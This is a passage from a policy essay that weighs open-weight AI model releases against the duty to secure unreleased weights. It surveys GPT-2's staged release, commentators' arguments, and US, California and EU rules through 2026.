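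Few organisations seem to campaign to end near-frontier releases outright. Scott Alexander, a writer sympathetic to the AI safety movement, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most of the movement's organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made opposition to open weights central to its work. He is neutral himself. He thinks that open models will eventually become too dangerous to permit, but that a campaign against them now would fail and use up political goodwill.

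Alexander favors waiting because he thinks harm from AI will probably start small. Before AI makes biological terrorism a thousand times more effective, it will make it twice as effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would frighten governments into acting. He acknowledges the argument's main weakness, which is that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a small attack might not happen in time.

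A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. If attempts happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and *t* years pass between the mild danger and the extreme one, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−*rt*).

If there is one attempt every two years and the two levels are one year apart, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI raised the rate to two a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%. All these figures are invented, but they show that waiting for a warning is a much better plan for hacking, which happens every day, than for biological attacks.

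Even if a warning came in time for a government to forbid the next release, the government couldn't recall the model that enabled the attack or the slightly better ones already online. Alexander doesn't discuss this limit, and Zuckerberg doesn't address it in his essay either. Zuckerberg proposes to adjust Meta's approach to biological risk if harmful examples emerge, and to concentrate on controlling dangerous materials in the meantime. Newton objected that Zuckerberg never explains how this would work for a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where society might not get a second chance.

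The best defence of the releases is that withholding one model achieves little when a similar one is already public. Lambert adds in *Kimi K3*, on his site Interconnects, that US restrictions on open models could leave American defenders with models that refuse security work while attackers elsewhere use good Chinese ones. He thinks heavy regulation would only slightly delay the inevitable and might lull people into thinking they no longer need to prepare.

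This defence works for releases that do little more than match public models, as gpt-oss did on most of OpenAI's biology tests. It doesn't justify a release that gives the public a dangerous ability for the first time, especially in biology. Critics are right to object to such a release, but their argument supports costly security, because criminals could do the same harm with a copy of the model stolen before its release.

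### Do developers raise the alarm too easily?

The oldest example is GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse on a large scale. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

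Commentators immediately disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision as a necessary part of responsible research. A post on the fast.ai website the next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made a case for release, though its author was undecided overall.

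OpenAI then published the model in stages. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and gave the larger versions to selected partners in AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) says the purpose was to leave time between releases to study the risks and benefits of each size. OpenAI published the full weights nine months after the first announcement.

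By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

OpenAI released the full model partly because of a survey in which people rated the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The medium-sized version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step added only 0.19 points, which made the release look harmless, but the two steps together added 0.84. This was an early example of how a series of small increases can hide a larger one. The lack of known misuse was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had been using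 only the smaller versions.

GPT-2, however, is a poor example of carelessness. People who remember it as a false alarm mostly credit OpenAI with a stronger claim than it made. OpenAI called its decision to delay release an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion. Publishing the model nine months later was consistent with this.

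More recent cases differ in who did the publishing.

| Closed model | The concern | Comparable open weights | Who published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | The same model, nine months later | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, if the safeguards were missing | A newer version, six months later | Meta |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attacks on software | GLM-5.3, four to five months later | Z.AI |

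Only OpenAI and Meta openly released models they had worried about, or similar ones. Anthropic did not, and a competitor's release of a similar model doesn't make Anthropic inconsistent. OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't fit the pattern either, because OpenAI had rated o3, a stronger model, below its High threshold before releasing gpt-oss. The charge of inconsistency is fair for some releases, but critics often apply it to the whole industry.

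Lambert made a more careful version of the argument in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also on Interconnects. He recalled that people had called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of alarm had passed. But he also wrote that open image models have already crossed a red line by making it easy to produce sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and he accepted that cyberattacks might be another such line.

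He also thought the cost of running a very large model would limit the damage at first. He roughly estimated that a model on the scale of Mythos might need about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. Many groups could afford that, but far more could download the file.

Lambert called it a "total blessing" that open models took six to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities. During that delay, people can watch how a new ability behaves under its developer's control and strengthen their systems, while a useful open ecosystem continues to grow behind the frontier. On this view, developers are right to publish older or weaker models while guarding their best ones, and the apparent inconsistency keeps the public safe. Lambert's site also signed the July letter.

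Three months later Lambert put the delay at only three to five months, and he still called it a "natural buffer". The shrinking estimate exposes a weakness in his argument, which is that nobody decides how long the delay should be. It depends on how fast closed developers advance and how fast others catch up, and a few months may be too short for hospitals or small companies to prepare. Although Lambert doesn't stress it, the delay also depends on weight security, because a thief could end it by posting the best closed model online.

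There is also some tension in his comments about Mythos. In July he wrote that publishing its weights would have had relatively minor consequences, and he considered the risks overhyped. If he was right, the delay spared the public little harm in that case. He replies that far stronger models are coming and that it would be unwise to abandon the arrangement before they arrive. That is reasonable, though the surge of software flaws in October later led him to ask whether he had been wrong about the risks.

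Lambert also observed that companies have an incentive to exaggerate their own models' abilities, while their competitors have an incentive to exaggerate the risks. These incentives do bear on whether the security argument is true, because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model and have to rely partly on the company's word. A warning is weaker evidence if the company would have issued it whether or not the risk was real.

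Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of new frontier models are truly dangerous, and that a company issues a warning about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. The chance that a model with a warning is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

If the company warns about 80% of its harmless models because warnings attract attention, the probability that a model it warns about is dangerous falls to 22%, and the public learns almost nothing from the warning. The model is just as dangerous as before, so careless warnings don't make the case for security false, but they give people less reason to believe it when it is true.

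A developer can avoid much of this criticism by saying exactly which ability it fears, in whose hands, without which safeguards, and compared with what is already public. If it later publishes a similar model, it can point to the condition that has changed. Meta explained its fears fairly well for Muse Spark in April, but it has yet to say what changed for Muse Spark Open. The critics are right about Meta on that point, though the fault lies more in its thin explanation in October than in the original warning.

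## How have policymakers read the combination?

Policymakers in the United States and the European Union have mostly seen no conflict between publishing some weights and guarding others. The main measures since 2024 let a company do both, and several require security only for weights the company keeps private. Under the American export rule of January 2025 and the EU's Code of Practice, whether a developer has to guard a closed model also depends partly on how capable the published models are.

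| Measure | Closed weights | Published weights | How it relates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Audits of the strongest models | No restriction for now | Complementary: closed models give early warning about open ones |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Export licences and secure storage for the most heavily trained models | Exempt | Linked: published models can raise the threshold for control |
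| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Security against criminals, insiders and other expected attackers | Security duty ends on publication | Linked: a stronger published model removes the duty |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Government help with security | Encouragement | Separate |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A public security plan that the company must follow | No security duty, but a risk summary at release | Separate |
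| White House framework, August 2026 | Voluntary review with secure storage | Excluded | Separate |

### Closed models as an early warning

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks of open models. One of its agencies, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models, and it admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them. This position was more guarded than Fortune (2024) suggested when it reported that the White House was coming out in favour of open models.

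The NTIA recommended audits of closed models that were stronger than the advanced open ones, so that officials could learn what open models would soon be able to do. It wanted the government to compel these audits where it had the authority. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A government that wants to restrict an ability has to act within that time, since it may be impossible to withdraw the ability once an open model has it.

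On this view the two practices support each other, since weight security also keeps a thief from cutting the runway short.

By 2026, however, open models trailed closed ones by only about two to seven months, depending on the test. The NTIA's study and the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice each took nine months. If officials start drafting a rule only when a closed model shows a dangerous ability, open models will probably have that ability before the rule is finished.

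The NTIA wanted the government to choose in advance a warning sign, a threshold and a set of possible responses for each risk. The strongest responses were to let the public use a model only through its developer's service, or to ban its distribution altogether. The NTIA thought such restrictions would require significant evidence and their success would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar limits.

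### An export rule tied to published models

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the first American export control on model weights, according to the law firm Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training it had taken at least 10^26 operations (single calculations). The government would normally have refused licences for most countries outside a group of close allies. Another law firm, Mintz (2025), noted that published weights needed no licence.

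The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, also let companies from allied countries keep controlled weights in some other countries, but only in a highly secure data centre. The data centre needed a yearly check by an outside assessor, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be stored on devices that held no other organisation's data.

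The conditions also covered how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions and secure it against extraction. For a model the size of Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the critical speed is

816 billion bytes / 15.8 million seconds = about 52,000 bytes a second,

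which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Most useful interfaces would have exceeded it.

These requirements exempted anyone who intentionally published weights, data or code. A company would have needed a licence to send its best closed weights to a Brazilian customer, but could have put the same weights online for the whole world, including China. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this undermined the aim of slowing China's AI development.

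The rule was more coherent than that criticism suggests. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. Marginal risk justifies that exemption, but it doesn't explain why a company could publish a model stronger than anything already public. There, the rule relied on companies' own judgement and their wish to keep selling their best models.

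A closed model needed a licence only if the number of operations used to train it reached 10^26 or the number used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was larger. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) pointed out that this threshold could rise as developers published larger models.

Counting operations is easier than measuring abilities, but because training methods improve, it could have freed closed models from control even if they were more capable than an openly published one. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a year later a competitor trains a closed model with 2.9 × 10^26. If training methods kept improving at the past rate of about 2.8 times a year, the closed model would be as capable as one trained with about 8.1 × 10^26 operations by the older methods. It would be far stronger than the published model but would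 need no licence because it used fewer operations.

In January 2025 the rule covered very few models, if any. Sidley reported an official estimate that fewer than five models worldwide exceeded the threshold, while WilmerHale reported that officials didn't think any model met the criteria yet. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

### What Washington considered in 2025 and 2026

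The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The administration wanted American open models to become the basis for business and research around the world. According to the law firm O’Melveny, the administration also valued open models because they let users avoid sending confidential data to a closed model's developer.

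The plan also called for stronger security, including government help for companies protecting their AI from hackers and insiders. The two aims fit together easily if the government helps a company protect the models it decides not to publish. But the plan gave developers no test for deciding which models were too dangerous to publish.

In the summer of 2026, officials argued about both closed American models and open Chinese ones. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to America's best models could undermine the president's strategy. The government thus intervened against models whose weights were private, while anyone could still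 download weaker models with no external filters.

An executive order of 3 June required a framework for testing advanced models before release. In early August officials showed companies the framework, which the White House didn't plan to publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was voluntary and covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it didn't clearly define either. The government would have 30 days to review a model. During that time the company would limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

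The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. It therefore called for tight security around an unreleased closed model but no review of an equally capable open one. If that policy still applied in October, Meta could publish Muse Spark Open without a review, whatever its abilities.

One argument for this exclusion is that open models usually trail closed ones, so the government would already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. That holds for a release well behind the frontier, but not for an open model with a new dangerous ability. Such a model needs a review before release more than any closed one does, because its developer can't withdraw it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Amodei had asked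 for tests on both open and closed models.

The other argument, over Chinese open models, had begun a year earlier. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), several parts of the government had considered acting:

- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory on threats from Chinese AI companies, which in practice would have discouraged American firms from using their models.
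- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models, using its powers to protect domestic supply chains.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all three.

In July 2026, Semafor reported that an unnamed senior official had not ruled out executive action on China-related concerns about open models. At the same briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of "securing and bolstering" the country's open-source ecosystem. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relayed a New York Times account of a debate over whether to intervene much more aggressively. It involved Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Howard Lutnick, the commerce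 secretary, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to that account, the administration considered sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open models.

Silicon Valley objected, and the signatories of the July letter on Microsoft's website argued that American leadership depended on a strong open ecosystem, not a single frontier model. The administration backed off for the time being. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute that was still under negotiation.

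None of these proposals concerned American developers publishing their own weights. Officials were mainly worried that Americans would depend on Chinese technology, and that worry is a reason to want more American open models. A U.S. ban on Chinese models would also have done little to reduce what a thief could get for free, since anyone outside the country could still download them.

### California's duty to guard unreleased weights

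California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, avoids any conflict by limiting its weight-security duty to unreleased models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If Astra and gpt-oss both exceed the training threshold, OpenAI has to explain how it protects Astra but not published copies of gpt-oss.

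SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company that promised only modest protection would comply by delivering it, though it would have to publish that promise on its website. It could redact details that would weaken its security or reveal trade secrets if published.

A competitor's open release doesn't reduce these duties. In judging catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If Kimi K3 gives someone the same help with a biological weapon as a closed OpenAI model, OpenAI still has to count that help toward its own model's risk. This baseline is like the fixed ones in the developers' own frameworks.

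Publishing a model's weights ends the duty to secure them but can create a duty to report on the model. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a covered model must publish a transparency report no later than the release. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, which can be a model card. Meta could therefore have met this requirement for Muse Spark Open without the full evaluation it had promised.

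The law is weaker on thefts that cause no known harm. A developer must tell the state about a theft of weights within 15 days if the theft has caused death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never meet that condition. This is another reason a lack of publicly known thefts is poor evidence that weights are safe.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by exaggerating the danger of a guarded model for publicity, or by playing down the danger of a model it is about to publish. Proving either would be hard while experts disagree about how to measure the risk.

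California's lawmakers also wrote in the findings at the start of the law that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need further legislation.

### The EU's moving line

The EU's rule is the most relevant to the charge of inconsistency, because under it open releases can remove a duty to guard closed models. The rule appears in the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can voluntarily use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones.

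Developers that sign the Code must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That goal is roughly SL3. They must also report how far their measures match standards or guidance such as RAND's. They must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files, run background checks on employees who could read or change the weights, and limit how fast data can leave through interfaces to the model. A developer that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same protection another way.

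A model is exempt from the duty to protect its weights if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Developers must still protect a closed model that only equals the best open one. For models that aren't exempt, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The exemption is a sensible way to avoid protecting obsolete models. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The exemption keeps the security duty on models near the frontier even if the threshold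 doesn't change.

Whether a model needs protection depends largely on how regulators compare two models that are good at different things. Kimi K3 and the April version of Muse Spark were about level in hazardous biology and chemistry, for example, so it would be hard to call Muse Spark inferior. A general benchmark could show that one model is better overall but miss the other's dangerous speciality. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing dangerous abilities. On that reading, a model that was worse overall but better at designing biological weapons would still need protection.

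### What happens when an open release moves the line

Suppose regulators can give each model a single capability score. In this invented example, company A's closed models score 100, 110, 120 and 130, company B's closed models score 105, 115 and 125, and the best open model scores 108.

| Event | A must guard | B must guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new release | 110, 120, 130 | 115, 125 | 5 |
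| A publishes its 110 model | 120, 130 | 115, 125 | 4 |
| A publishes its 120 model instead | 130 | 125 | 2 |
| A publishes its 130 model instead | None | None | 0 |
| Another company publishes a model that scores 120 | 120, 130 | 125 | 3 |

A stronger open release can only reduce the number of models the companies must guard, so a developer can shrink both its own duties and its competitors' by publishing. In the last row, A's model with a score of 120 needs protection because it ties with the best open model.

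But the saving would usually be small. Suppose A pays $150 million a year for a secure network and staff as long as it has any model to guard, plus $5 million for each model it guards. Publishing the 120 model would cut A's annual bill from $165 million to $155 million and save B $5 million. A would probably lose more than the $10 million it saved in sales of the model it gave away.

To avoid the whole $165 million, A would have to publish its best model, and the duty would return as soon as it trained a better one. A company can't dismantle a secure network and rebuild it for each new model, so a frontier developer has little reason to publish for the sake of the exemption. The exemption matters more to a company that wants to publish all its models anyway. In 2024 Meta had no stronger model than Llama 3.1, so under a rule like this it would have had no weights to guard on the day of the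 release.

In practice, other companies have usually been the first to release the open models that exempt closed ones from European security duties. gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Spark Open all trailed Chinese open models in general ability, so they would have exempted few closed models that weren't exempt already. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to surpass GPT-5. Chinese companies may have removed more of these duties than Google, OpenAI and Meta have.

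The Code has separate rules against publishing a model that is too dangerous, and without them the exemption would be harder to defend. Before putting any covered model on the market, a developer must judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Its safeguards must also be strong enough for the planned release method, and the Code lists fine-tuning attacks among those they may have to withstand. If regulators enforce these requirements, a company can't avoid the cost of guarding a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

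Ignoring a developer's own releases when setting the threshold for weight security would remove any incentive to release weights just to avoid securing other models. OpenAI's voluntary clause does this by counting only other developers' releases. But this approach could make a developer guard a model weaker than one it had already released, which would waste money if the only aim were to keep dangerous abilities from thieves.

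A more serious problem is that the exemption is based only on the risk of theft, while the security commitment also covers insiders who sabotage a model and outsiders who tamper with its training data. Once a stronger open model appears, the developer no longer has to protect its closed model under this commitment, even if that model writes code for millions of customers who would be harmed by a backdoor. The AI Act may still require more, since following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Regulators could fix this by ending only the duty to keep the weights secret and keeping the duty to protect the model's integrity for as long as people use it.

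The Code also supports guarding weights first and publishing them later. Samwald and colleagues list withholding a model's weights "initially" among the possible safety measures, along with widening access as the developer learns how people use the model. Meta followed this sequence with Muse Spark 1.2, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2.

### Have officials used the releases as an argument?

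Commentators argue more clearly than officials in these debates that open releases undercut weight security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a version of this argument about export controls. The officials quoted in press accounts of the 2026 debate over open models were concerned with Chinese competition, national security and access to American technology. None of them cited gpt-oss, Gemma or Muse Spark in those accounts as a reason to weaken or strengthen security for closed weights.

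The NTIA did cite a Meta release, but to show that a fixed numerical threshold soon goes out of date. Biden's executive order had defined powerful models partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. The NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet that definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on several benchmarks. The same problem applies to the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in the later rules.

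Senator Blunt Rochester's August 2026 letter to Meta came closer to the subject, but it was about the break-in during testing, two months before the company published Muse Spark Open.
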